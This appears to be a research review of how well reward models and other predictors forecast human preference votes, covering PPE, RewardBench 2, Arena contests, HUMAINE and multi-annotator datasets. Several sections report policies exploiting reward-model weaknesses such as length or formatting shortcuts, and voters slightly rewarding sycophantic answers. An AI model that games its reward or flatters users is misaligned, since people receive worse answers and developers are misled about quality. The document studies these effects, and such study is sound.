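| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

Training with the best reward model raised the small Llama model's score by 38 points on the Arena's scale, which means winning about 55% of votes against the original version. The original 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 1228, so the gain covers about three-quarters of the gap between the two models. All nine reward models were popular and had done well on RewardBench, the standard benchmark of the time, but four of them produced policies that scored no higher than the model they started from. The error margins overlap, so training with these four may simply have made no difference.

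### Which measures predicted the votes

Accuracy on individual votes predicted the Arena scores better than any other measure on the human-preference set. How well a reward model ranked the 20 chatbots had almost no correlation with those scores. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked the chatbots best of the nine reward models but had the lowest accuracy on individual votes. Ranking chatbots averages over many comparisons, so errors on individual pairs can cancel out. In training, the policy learns from each pair separately, so a wrong label teaches it to favor the response people liked less.

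The correctness set predicted the votes somewhat less well than accuracy on human preferences, and mathematics was its most informative subject. Scores on RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes. This result calls for some caution because the team chose reward models from near the top of RewardBench, and any measure looks less informative when all the candidates score well on it.

Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories predicted the resulting policy's performance better than its average accuracy did. The correlation with the Arena scores peaked at 0.80 when they summarised accuracy by a low quantile across categories such as coding, mathematics and hard prompts. They suggest that a policy in training can exploit any area where its reward model is weak.

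They report an overall correlation of 0.77 between their evaluations and the votes, but a correlation across only nine reward models is very uncertain. The usual 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. They also compared many combinations of measure and category, and the highest of many correlations tends to overstate the true relationship.

The accuracies in the table correlate with the Arena scores at 0.71. Without the two Athene models, which four of the PPE researchers had helped to build, the correlation drops to 0.28. The experiment is therefore good evidence that two accurate reward models produced policies people liked, but much weaker evidence that accuracy can distinguish among the other seven. The accuracies come from the team's online summary, *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, where the caption labels them as scores on the hard prompts, although later papers quote the same figures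 as scores for the whole set.

Because it used DPO, the experiment also provides limited evidence about overoptimisation. The reward models scored only the starting model's answers, not the policy's outputs as they changed. Frick and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning, which does involve scoring those changing outputs, may require different qualities in a reward model.

### RewardBench 2 and the choice of training method

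*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, replaced RewardBench with a harder test. It has 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. In five of its six subjects, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing earns 25%. The sixth contains questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring any of the correct ones. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

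*RewardBench 2* tested how well its scores predict a reward model's performance in two uses. For best-of-N selection, 113 reward models chose among 16 answers to each question from seven other benchmarks. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its choices was 0.87. *RM-Bench* (2024) had found a similar relationship for programming and mathematics.

When Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train policies by reinforcement learning, the relationship between a reward model's score and the policy's quality mostly disappeared. Low scores somewhat predicted poor results, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly because they were built on a different family of language model from the policy, or were trained on a different kind of prompt. Malik and colleagues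 therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the reward model itself.

Two things could explain the difference between the two uses. Best-of-N selection with 16 answers stays close to the starting policy, so the reward model scores text similar to the text it was tested on, whereas reinforcement learning can move the policy much further away. Reinforcement learning also depends on more than the order of the scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) argues that accuracy alone is an inadequate measure, and Malik's team cite its finding that the spread of scores matters too. A policy could learn slowly from a reward model that ranked its answers perfectly but gave them nearly identical scores.

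Both of these experiments used benchmarks to evaluate the policies. The benchmarks measure whether a policy got better at mathematics or at following instructions, which overlaps with what people prefer but is not the same. PPE is still unusual in that its 12,190 votes came from people.

### Length, format and other shortcuts

A reward model can predict a choice correctly for a reason that won't hold once the policy starts to exploit it, and length is the best-known example. In the PPE results, a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which as its name suggests predicts preferences from length, reached 59.8% accuracy, higher than three of the nine reward models used in the training experiment.

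Length helps predict votes on existing outputs. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, gave reward models four features of each answer: its length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and its similarity to the prompt. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, this raised ROC-AUC, a measure of how well scores separate preferred from rejected answers, from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84. A developer who only wants to forecast votes should use these features, but one who plans to train a policy has reason to be wary of them, because a policy can easily make its answers longer without making them better.

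Benchmarks can contain shortcuts too. For *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose surface patterns, each written as short code that checks whether a text contains it. They kept the patterns that were associated with the labels in two separate samples. The method found several such patterns in RewardBench 2, but this small case study did not test whether any reward model relies on them.

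One remedy is to give less weight to training pairs that the reward model seems to be judging by style rather than content. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) used simple rules to rewrite each winning answer with plainer formatting, wording or tone while keeping its content. If the rewrite changed the score margin a lot, or dropped the winner's score below the loser's, the pair counted for less in the Bradley–Terry loss. They repeated the check throughout training because weights calculated only once, at the start, produced a worse model than ordinary training did. On the hardest part of *RM-Bench*, which tests whether a reward model can judge content regardless of style, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for an 8-billion-parameter one. The team did not train a policy with either model, so it is unknown whether the improvement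 would persist when a policy is optimised against them.

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy in separate runs with two generative reward models. The reward models were almost equally accurate on three benchmarks, including the preference part of PPE, where they scored 65.2% and 65.1%. Predicted scores rose steadily in both runs. One policy kept improving on outside benchmarks, while the other collapsed.

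The researchers then had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each preference and check whether the reward model's written explanation matched it. On the PPE pairs that the reward models judged correctly, the reward model used to train the successful policy gave a mismatched reason 36.9% of the time, compared with 62.4% for the one used to train the policy that collapsed. In a typical mismatch, the reward model chose a sympathetic reply over a cold one because the sympathetic reply used bullet points.

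Across all the reward models tested, accuracy correlated only weakly with the quality of the policy (0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark). Counting a judgement as correct only if the reason also matched raised the correlation to between 0.92 and 0.96. Much of that difference comes from the one policy that collapsed. Without it, accuracy looks much more useful, though checking the reasons still helps. Among the six other trained policies whose results the paper lists, plain accuracy correlates with quality at 0.65 to 0.81 and the stricter measure at 0.81 to 0.92.

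Lai and colleagues also used the check in training, rewarding the reward model only when both its choice and its reason were right. Ordinary training, which rewards the choice alone, had raised a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on one benchmark from 74.1% to 75.5% but increased mismatched reasons from 40.0% to 46.9%. With the stricter rule, accuracy reached 76.3% and mismatches fell to 29.2%. The policy trained with this reward model averaged 61.7 across eight benchmarks, compared with 59.4 for the policy trained with the ordinarily trained one and 53.9 for the starting model. No human votes on these policies are available. Gemini wrote the reference reasons, so the method rewards agreement with Gemini's account of why people chose as they did.

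## HUMAINE and Chatbot Arena: how well the next vote can be predicted

Predicting votes can also be the goal itself, rather than a step in training a policy. In May 2024 the group behind Chatbot Arena, then called LMSYS, and the competition site Kaggle offered $100,000 in prizes for the best predictors of Chatbot Arena visitors' votes. The organisers gave contestants just over 55,000 conversations, with answers from more than 70 models and the vote on each pair, and kept another 25,000 for a hidden test (Arena, 2024).

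### Scoring three outcomes

A visitor could prefer answer A, prefer answer B or call a tie, so contestants had to submit three probabilities for each conversation. Kaggle scored these probabilities by log loss. A contestant who always gave each outcome a probability of one-third would score ln 3, or about 1.099.

In *Kaggle August 2024*, the contestant jaekang (2024) tested the scoring on random guesses. Random probabilities scored 1.349, and choosing one outcome at random with complete certainty scored 23.781.

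Contestants therefore hedged even when the outcome looked obvious. Li, in *Kaggle 4th Place Solution LMSYS Chatbot Arena Human Preference Predictions*, describes two rules that the fourth-placed team set after looking at the training votes. If one of the two answers was empty, the team gave the other an 88% chance of winning. If the two answers were identical, it gave a tie 88% and each answer 6%. If those numbers match how people voted, about one in eight visitors shown identical answers still picked a winner, and nobody could have predicted which one from the texts alone.

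The contest drew 1,849 teams. The tracking site CLIST lists a log loss of 0.99 for 79th place and 1.09 for 1,231st place, the latter barely better than the uniform guess. The winner's log loss was therefore at most 0.99. A log loss of 0.99 means giving the actual outcome a probability of about 37% (as a geometric mean), compared with 33% for the uniform guess.

That improvement means more than its size suggests, because three-way log loss is hard to lower. Suppose 30% of votes are unpredictable ties and the rest split evenly between A and B. A predictor that always outputs these shares has a log loss of 1.096. Picking the winner of decisive votes with 70% accuracy and calibrated confidence lowers that only to 1.04. A score of 0.99 therefore takes a fairly good predictor.

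Golubev reports in *Chatbot Arena Human Preference Predictions* that the winning team trained models of about 70 billion parameters on five different splits of the data, trained 9-billion-parameter models to reproduce the larger models' probabilities, and averaged the small models into one, which it submitted. The final ranking brought what Golubev calls a significant shake-up, in which Golubev's own team fell to 33rd, so small differences in rank near the top probably meant little.

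Arena's announcement gives no dates for the hidden votes. The contest tested predictions on new conversations, but it is unclear whether those conversations came later than the ones used for training.

### Votes cast after the deadline

The next contest did test predictions of later votes. WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining, ran its 2025 Cup, which had $50,000 in prizes, with Kaggle and LMSYS on Arena votes in many languages. Contestants had to submit by 3 February 2025. *Position* (2025), a paper by Kaggle staff about AI competitions, explains that the organisers then scored the entries on conversations gathered after that deadline. Neither the contestants nor the developers of the language models they started from could have trained on those votes.

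There were only two outcomes this time, so the results are easier to interpret. A contestant posting as ohmatheus reached 68.8% accuracy after one pass through the training data, enough for the top 100, and reported that the leader had 70.9%. Both figures date from January 2025, before the entries were scored on new conversations, so they don't show how much accuracy the entries lost on later votes.

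Predictions will probably lose some accuracy on later votes as the site changes. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025. In that period the site launched a new interface, and its visitors moved towards harder prompts and more coding. New models also join the site all the time.

Training on votes seems to help. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports 62.9% agreement between Arena voters and an 8-billion-parameter LLM judge that was not trained on votes. This is several points below the WSDM contestants, though they were tested on different votes.

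A predictor can get some votes right without reading the answers if it knows which model tends to be better at which kind of request. The system in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) receives only the prompt and the names of the two models, and estimates which model will win. On 41,507 held-out votes among 34 models, it had a lower log loss than a predictor based on the overall leaderboard, and more training data improved it further.

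### The ELOQUENT task and its four answers

A smaller contest, described in *Overview of the Preference Prediction Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 lab* (Mikhailov, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), used paid annotators. Fifteen native English speakers compared language models' replies to 125 instructions, making 1,242 comparisons in all. They judged five criteria separately. For each one they could answer that reply A was better, reply B was better, both were good or both were bad, so random guessing is right 25% of the time.

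| System | Relevance | Naturalness | Truthfulness | Safety | Overall quality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerbaNexAI (winner) | 45.9% | 30.3% | 75.2% | 94.2% | 39.4% | 57.0% |
| FHS (submitted late) | 51.1% | 44.4% | 80.5% | 83.3% | 10.1% | 53.9% |
| UTK | 40.0% | 33.0% | 38.6% | 49.0% | 33.0% | 38.7% |
| Baseline: Llama 3.1 8B with a simple prompt | 33.8% | 29.2% | 18.0% | 18.0% | 49.6% | 29.7% |

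The winner's average depends heavily on safety and truthfulness. Most replies to ordinary instructions are harmless, so "both are good" was probably the usual answer on safety, and a system given examples could learn to answer that way. VerbaNexAI's system retrieved similar comparisons from the training data and put them in the prompt of a 1-billion-parameter model. The baseline was given no examples and did worse than chance on both safety and truthfulness.

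On overall quality, which is closest to an ordinary preference vote, the winner scored about ten points below the baseline, and no entry beat the baseline. With only three entries and a small dataset, this is weak evidence of what the best methods could do. But it shows that much of an average score can come from questions on which annotators nearly always give the same answer.

### Five million votes

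By 2026 Arena had far more votes to train on than any contestant. In *DualEval*, a paper from Berkeley and Arena, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) used an internal 32-billion-parameter reward model, trained on more than five million preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. They tested it and a public 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series on the same held-out votes, excluding ties.

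| Kind of prompt | Pairs | Arena's reward model | Skywork-Reward-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Other expert questions | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| Everyday requests | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |

Over all 891 pairs, Arena's model was right about 75% of the time and the public model about 62%. The samples are small, so each of Arena's figures has a margin of error of four to six points. Mathematics stands out, presumably because a wrong answer is often easy to recognise.

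The public model's result is surprisingly low. A related model of the same size, built on Llama instead of Qwen, had predicted the visitor's choice in 77.3% of the Arena votes in Preference Proxy Evaluations. The different base model may explain some of the gap, but the newer votes also compare different models' answers, and Li and colleagues selected prompts by topic. A high score on one collection of Arena votes evidently doesn't ensure a similar score on another.

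These figures are not forecasts either, because the reward model may have been trained on votes cast after the ones it was tested on. The everyday requests come from Arena's release of 140,000 conversations collected between April and July 2025, and the paper gives no cut-off date for the training votes.

*DualEval* also reports 68–81% agreement on Arena comparisons for its main method, which jointly estimates model ability and question difficulty. This is agreement with preferences derived from the reward model's scores, not human votes, so it is not comparable to the accuracies in the table.

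Chatbot rankings depended heavily on the choice of reward model. Li and colleagues ranked 18 leading models on everyday requests using only the scores from each of two reward models, and the two rankings had a correlation of just 0.25.

### HUMAINE

*The State of HUMAINE* is the most detailed account of why votes are hard to predict. It covers 50,769 decisive votes on 51 models, cast up to June 2026 by 23,707 members of the public in the UK and the US. Its publisher, Prolific, sells researchers access to paid participants. Each voter talked to two anonymous models about whatever mattered to them, then compared the two on task performance, communication style, how smoothly the interaction went, and trust and ethics. They also named an overall winner.

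To predict that winner, Prolific extracted features such as length, structure, hedging and sycophancy from each conversation and added quality scores from a language model. It predicted the winner both directly and by combining predictions of the four separate ratings. Accuracy levelled off at about 66% with both methods. It was the same on held-out annotators, whereas InstructGPT's reward model lost 2.8 points on annotators outside its training data. This result is reassuring but unsurprising, because a predictor built from general features of conversations is unlikely to learn the habits of particular raters.

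Prolific then tried to do better:

| What Prolific tried | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Tuning, calibration, dropping the noisiest of the four ratings | Within half a point of 66% |
| Sentence embeddings in place of the features | Fell to about 59% |
| An LLM judge reading both conversations side by side, including a version given the rater's past reasoning | Moved by about a point |
| A mixture model with hidden classes of preference | No gain |
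| New features proposed by a language model | Fell by 1.4 points |

Sentence embeddings turn a text into a list of numbers that mostly reflects its subject. Prolific says they performed poorly because they capture what a conversation was about but not how good it was.

In the last attempt in the table, a language model explained choices people had made. Prolific turned the explanations into features, such as whether an answer cited named sources or committed to a recommendation, then had the conversations rescored for those features without revealing the winner. The explanations had sounded convincing, but using the blind scores made prediction slightly worse. The same check is useful whenever a language model is asked why people preferred an answer, because a model told which answer won can find something good about it regardless.

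Most of the errors came from close comparisons. When the winner was clear, the measured difference in quality was more than twice as large and prediction was easy.

### What was stable in a person

Knowing who the rater was did not help Prolific predict the winner, so it looked at how people reached their decisions. It checked whether each of the four ratings in a vote agreed with the overall choice, was tied, or favoured the other model, and found three main patterns. In about 42% of votes, nearly all the ratings favoured the same model (a "sweep"). In 41%, the decision rested on some of the ratings while the others were tied (a "focus"). In the remaining 17%, at least one rating favoured the model that lost (a "flip").

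Raters tended to repeat these patterns. Among the 9,681 raters with at least two comparisons, a person who had shown one of the finer-grained versions of a pattern was 2.7 times as likely as chance to show it again, across different topics and pairs of models. Satisfaction also varied with the pattern. Raters scored how likely they were to use the winner again on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 4.52 after a sweep and 4.27 after a flip.

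Part of this stability may come from how people fill in forms. Someone who ticks the same side on every question to finish quickly will produce repeated sweeps, whatever they think of the answers. The patterns are also calculated from the ratings, so they describe a vote only after it has been cast. Prolific acknowledges this second limit and is now giving participants psychological questionnaires to see whether anything measured beforehand predicts how they judge.

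Raters also differed in how readily they called ties, and here a rater's voting history did improve prediction. Prolific measured this with AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen decisive vote above a randomly chosen tie, where 0.5 is chance. Adding the rater's past votes raised AUC from 0.56 to between 0.65 and 0.70.

Prolific concludes that people differ in how they decide and whether they commit to a choice, but largely agree on which answer is better. There is little evidence for that agreement, because HUMAINE has just over two decisive votes per person and only 2,386 raters had made five or more comparisons. One or two earlier votes are very little evidence of someone's taste, so it is not surprising that using them failed to improve the prediction. The two parts of the conclusion are also in some tension, since a person who reliably puts trust ahead of task performance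 should be easier to predict whenever one model is more trustworthy and the other more capable.

### How little demographics explained

Prolific says that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain about 1% of how people judge. The only matching figure it reports is for how engaged raters were, judged by how much they wrote in optional comments. For the patterns of judgement, it reports a Cramér's V of about 0.05, where 0 means no association and 1 means a complete one. Both figures are very small, and neither directly measures whether demographics predict which answer someone will choose, although adding a rater's profile to the predictor didn't help predict that choice.

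Demographics did affect the rankings. DeepSeek's models and Qwen's flagship ranked three or four places higher in the US than in the UK, and the Claude Opus and GPT chat models ranked three or four places lower. Demographics can affect rankings even when they are almost useless for predicting individual votes. If 52% of Americans and 50% of Britons prefer some model to its rival, knowing a voter's country barely helps predict that person's vote. But averaged over thousands of votes, a difference of two percentage points can move a model several places when it is nearly tied with its neighbours in the ranking. Developers should therefore keep demographic information when predicting how a whole country will vote, though they could ignore it when predicting one person's vote.

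### Substance, flattery and length

To find out which features people reward, Prolific used 49,383 votes to estimate how much a conversation's odds of winning change when it scores one standard deviation higher than the other on a given feature. It first ignored which models were involved, then added a Bradley–Terry strength for each model to separate the appeal of an answer from the general quality of the model that wrote it.

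| Feature | Odds ratio, ignoring the model | Odds ratio, allowing for model strength | Chance of winning an otherwise even contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substance (achieving the user's goal) | 1.49 | 1.28 | 56% |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 1.12 | 53% |
| Verbosity | 0.94 | 0.96 | 49% |

The last column converts the middle one into a probability. Even a clear lead in substance changes the chance of winning by only six percentage points, which helps to explain why it is hard to get far above 60% accuracy with a predictor built from such features.

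People slightly favoured flattering answers, regardless of the answer's quality. They also slightly disfavoured answers that hedged appropriately (an odds ratio of 0.91 for the better-calibrated answer). Features that helped included genuine engagement (1.31) and attention to the user's own situation (1.21). Prolific found that reasoning models scored very well for helpfulness, completeness and trustworthiness but ranked in the bottom half for preference, and it suspects that these models lack engagement.

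The gap between the two figures for sycophancy matters for training because a pooled reward model fitted to these votes without allowing for model strength could learn a bonus for flattery more than twice as large as the real one. The first figure is higher, so the more flattering models must on average have been the stronger ones. Prolific instead attributes the gap to weak models that happen to be sycophantic. But if the flattering models were usually the weak ones, flattery would go together with losing, and ignoring model strength would make it look less attractive than it is. The estimate of 1.12 doesn't depend on which explanation is right.

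HUMAINE and Chatbot Arena differ most in how length relates to votes. In Preference Proxy Evaluations, a baseline that predicts Chatbot Arena votes from length was right 59.8% of the time, whereas more verbose answers in HUMAINE lost slightly more often than they won. The two groups of voters may have different preferences, or the two studies may have measured length differently. A language model scored the features of the HUMAINE answers, and a high verbosity score may indicate padding more than the number of words.

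The qualities that decide votes have also been changing. Prolific compared "taste wins", where the more effective answer won without the help of length or flattery, with "cheap wins", where a less effective but wordier or more flattering answer won. Taste wins were 2.5 times as common overall, but their lead shrank from about 10 percentage points in mid-2025 to about 6 in 2026. Prolific thinks this is because the models have become closer in substance, so superficial differences decide more votes. If so, a predictor fitted to the 2025 votes would give too little weight to those differences in 2026, and more of the votes would be on close comparisons, which are the hardest to predict. Prolific does not report testing whether a predictor trained on earlier votes can predict later ones.

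### Whether 66% is a ceiling

Prolific calls 66% accuracy a hard wall and supports this with a factor analysis of the rating form. A single factor explains 65% of the variance in the five answers each person gave, which suggests that people mostly record one overall impression. Prolific treats this 65% as a natural ceiling on accuracy and says its match with the 66% is "probably not a coincidence".

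The similarity between the 65% and the 66% is very likely a coincidence, because they measure different things on different scales. The 65% measures how closely a person's five answers go together, and the 66% measures how well the conversations predict one of those answers. If every rater tossed a coin and chose the winning side on all five questions, one factor would explain all of the variance, but no predictor could beat 50%. If the five questions were unrelated but everyone agreed on the answer to each, the largest factor would explain only about a fifth of the variance, but a good predictor could be right every time.

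Accuracy and variance explained also have different baselines, since random guessing is right half the time but explains none of the variance. If predictions and votes are both split evenly between the two models, 66% accuracy corresponds to a correlation of 0.32, or about 10% of the variance explained.

The agreement ceiling must be at least 66%, but it could be much higher. Estimating it more precisely would require several votes per pair, and in HUMAINE only the person who took part in a conversation judges it. The claim that people largely agree on which answer is better has therefore not been tested directly.

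The methods may also have been too weak. None of the attempts Prolific lists used a standard reward model, which is a language model fine-tuned on the votes themselves. Arena's reward model reached about 75% accuracy on decisive votes from its own site, with a hundred times as many training pairs. Stiennon and colleagues gained about 1.1 points of accuracy each time they doubled their data, and at that rate a hundredfold increase would add about 7 points. This estimate is rough, because their task was summarising Reddit posts and HUMAINE's conversations may be harder to judge, but it makes a fixed limit at 66% doubtful. Outsiders can't easily settle the question because Prolific withholds the conversations to keep developers from training on them. The company also has a commercial interest in the conclusion that software cannot replace its participants.

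Leaving out ties probably made the 66% accuracy higher than it would be for all votes. People who call a tie often have no strong preference, so a predictor forced to pick a winner for them would do little better than chance. The 2024 Kaggle contestants also had to predict ties, which is one reason their scores look so poor by comparison.

The predictor gets 34% of decisive votes wrong. These errors could reflect lasting differences between people, qualities of the conversations that the features miss, or choices that the same person would not make twice. Prolific says that telling a missed signal from inconsistency requires a test–retest study, and it plans to run one by showing the same people the same comparisons a second time.

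## Artificial Hivemind: twenty-five annotators on every comparison

HUMAINE has one judge per conversation, and most InstructGPT comparisons have one annotator. A single label can't show whether another person would have made the same choice.

Datasets with a few labels per pair suggest that disagreement is common. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual labels behind MultiPref, which has four annotators on each of 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five on each of 12,000. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different outputs and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this measure, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged.

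The researchers then read samples of these pairs to find out why. Length was the most common cause, contributing to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. For example, two answers about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long. Ambiguous prompts contributed to about a fifth of the disagreements, and errors in the outputs contributed to 14% in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Most of the disagreement was therefore about taste or interpretation, and more careful annotators would not remove it.

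Four labels are still too few to measure how a population splits. Four annotators will all choose the same output 12.5% of the time if people divide evenly between the two, and 41% of the time if they divide 80 to 20.

### Fifty prompts and 31,250 judgements

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 25 judgements on every item. They chose 50 open-ended prompts from real chatbot conversations, such as requests for slogans and advertisements, and built ten pairs of outputs for each. With 25 annotators judging each pair, this gave 12,500 comparisons. Annotators could call either output much better or slightly better, or say the two were similar. The team also had 25 people score each of 15 outputs per prompt from 1 to 5, which gave 18,750 separate ratings.

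The 2,296 annotators came from Prolific, HUMAINE's publisher. All spoke English as their first language, and nearly three-quarters were American or British. Different groups of 25 judged different items, so the data show how judgements of an item vary across a group but very little about any one person's taste.

The paper's title refers to its other main finding, that language models give very similar answers to open-ended requests. The team asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most answers fell into two clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver. If models keep converging, annotators will more often have to choose between outputs that differ little.

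### Entropy as a measure of disagreement

Jiang and colleagues measured disagreement on each item by its Shannon entropy. If a share pᵢ of annotators chose option i, then

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is 0 when everyone chooses the same option. It is highest when choices are evenly split, at 1 bit for two options and about 2.32 bits for five.

If 25 people choose between two outputs and split 13 to 12, the shares are 0.52 and 0.48, and the entropy is 0.999 bits. If they split 24 to 1, the shares are 0.96 and 0.04, and the entropy is 0.24 bits. A dataset that keeps only the majority's choice records both pairs the same way, as a win for one output. But a single predicted winner can match at most 52% of the annotators on the first pair and 96% on the second.

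Even 25 votes give only a rough estimate of the wider population's split. A 13–12 result is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 32% to 72%.

Entropy also ignores how far apart the options are. If 13 people call output A much better and 12 call it slightly better, the entropy is again 0.999 bits, although everyone prefers A. Jiang and colleagues found that entropy was high on most pairs, probably partly because people who shared a preference rated its strength differently. As a check, they also calculated entropy after merging the five options into three.

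Annotators may disagree on different pairs depending on how they are asked. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had the same people judge 720 pairs twice, once by rating each output separately and once by comparing the two. Overall agreement was similar (weighted kappa of 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for comparisons), but the sets of pairs with strong disagreement overlapped by only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each pair had just two annotators, so chance could explain much of the mismatch.

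### How closely model scores followed the ratings

Jiang and colleagues compared the average human ratings with scores from six reward models, four LLM judges (two models, each with two scoring guides) and 56 ordinary language models. For the ordinary models they used *perplexity*, which is low when a model predicts a text well, and counted lower perplexity as a better score. The table gives the average correlation for each kind of scorer, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

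| Scorer | All 750 outputs | Most similar 60%, chosen within each prompt | Most similar 60%, chosen across all prompts | 120 outputs with the highest entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.361 | 0.412 | 0.242 | 0.170 |
| Reward models | 0.330 | 0.312 | 0.178 | 0.292 |
| LLM judges | 0.305 | 0.248 | 0.138 | 0.287 |

On average, perplexity tracked the ratings slightly better than the reward models did, even though it involves no preference data. The reward models' scores ranged from 0.08 for a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model to 0.46 for the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model, which was higher than every perplexity score. This test also puts reward models at a disadvantage, because Bradley–Terry training doesn't make scores comparable across prompts.

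Comparing two answers to the same prompt removes that problem, but the six reward models did worse on pairs, with an average correlation of about 0.20. The next table shows results for individual models on all 500 pairs, on the 65% that people found most similar in quality, and on the 65% with the most disagreement.

| Scorer | All pairs | Most similar in quality | Most disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
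| Tulu 3 8B reward model | 0.404 | 0.223 | 0.169 |
| INF-ORM 70B reward model | 0.246 | 0.157 | 0.108 |
| Skywork 27B reward model (v0.2) | 0.158 | 0.038 | −0.001 |
| GPT-4o as LLM judge, overall quality | 0.239 | 0.204 | 0.032 |
| Perplexity under Tulu 3 70B | 0.463 | 0.360 | 0.319 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that models match human judgement less well when outputs are similar in quality or when people disagree about which is better. They suggest this is because developers train models mostly on pairs with clearer differences and more agreement.

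At least part of the drop is a statistical effect of choosing the subsets. When human scores vary less, the same amount of error in a model's scores lowers the correlation more. Suppose a model's scores have a correlation of 0.40 with human scores. If a subset halves the spread of the human scores and the model's errors stay the same size, the correlation falls to 0.21. The Tulu reward model's drop on similar pairs, from 0.404 to 0.223, is about that large.

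The ratings fit this explanation. When the team chose similar outputs within each prompt, large differences between prompts remained, and the correlations for perplexity and reward models hardly fell or even rose. When the team chose similar outputs across all prompts, this removed those differences too, and every correlation fell sharply. The results for disagreement also depend on how it is measured. When the team ranked outputs by the share of annotators outside the largest group, instead of by entropy, the reward models' correlation on the 120 most disputed outputs was 0.363, slightly higher than on the full set.

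Zhang and colleagues tested more directly whether reward models are less confident when a comparison is close. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model on MultiPref's majority labels. On held-out pairs where annotators agreed on a winner, the model gave the output it scored higher an average 79% probability of being preferred. On pairs that most annotators called a tie, the average was still 66%. For a public 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, the averages were 84% and 76%. When annotators preferred different outputs, both models were about as confident as when annotators agreed.

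### Training on vote shares

The simplest way to predict a split is to train on it. If a share q of annotators chose output A, and Δ is A's score minus B's, the Bradley–Terry loss becomes

loss = −q log σ(Δ) − (1 − q) log(1 − σ(Δ))

This loss is lowest when Δ is 0.08 for the 13–12 pair and 3.18 for the 24–1 pair. With majority labels, q is 1 for both pairs, so the loss keeps falling as Δ grows. With vote shares, a 96% forecast for the winner of the 13–12 pair has a loss of 1.57, compared with 0.69 for the correct forecast of 52%.

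This requires several labels per pair, but the developer can get the same effect by treating each person's vote as a separate training example. Even one label per pair gives the right target on average, if the annotator is drawn at random and the model sees enough similar pairs. Developers with a fixed budget therefore have to choose between collecting more votes per pair and labelling more pairs. Stiennon and colleagues mostly chose more pairs.

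In practice the gain can be small. When Zhang and colleagues trained on every MultiPref label instead of the majority's choice, the model's average confidence fell from 79% to 67% on pairs the annotators agreed on and from 66% to 58% on ties, so the gap between them narrowed from 13 points to 9.

*PrivacyAlign* (2026) keeps some information about how strongly people felt. It converts each vote to a number from −2 to +2 and trains a generative reward model to predict the average. But an average of zero could mean that everyone called a tie, or that half the annotators strongly preferred one output and half strongly preferred the other. A Bradley–Terry model has a similar limitation, because it can represent disagreement only by moving the two scores closer together.

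### Margins for pairs on which people agree

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, tried to gain some of the benefit without collecting more human labels. They asked Llama 3 70B to judge every training pair ten times, with some randomness in its answers, and used the split to set a margin. If v of the n judgements favour output A,

m = |v − n/2| / (n/2)

loss = −log σ(score of the chosen output − score of the rejected output − m)

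The margin is 1 when all ten judgements agree, 0.4 for a 7–3 split and 0 for an even one. An evenly split pair therefore has the ordinary loss, while a unanimous pair needs a score difference one point larger to reach the same loss. The method pushes the scores of agreed pairs further apart but does not bring those of contested pairs closer together. The score difference also no longer converts directly into a vote share.

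The team tested the method on 150 pairs of outputs. Three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each output, and the team averaged their estimates. On prompts with several good answers, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.572 to 0.626. On two datasets not used in training, it rose from 0.377 to 0.488. It barely changed on prompts with a single correct answer. These results are encouraging, but the test was small and used annotators' guesses about how people would split rather than actual votes. The method also depends on whether one language model's repeated answers vary where people disagree.

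### Giving each output a spread of scores

In *distributional preference learning*, the reward model predicts a range of scores for each output instead of a single number. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell designed this method in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) to deal with hidden context, their term for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the model's input, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions the annotator followed.

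One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each output and assumes that the scores follow a normal distribution. The chance that people prefer A to B is then

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

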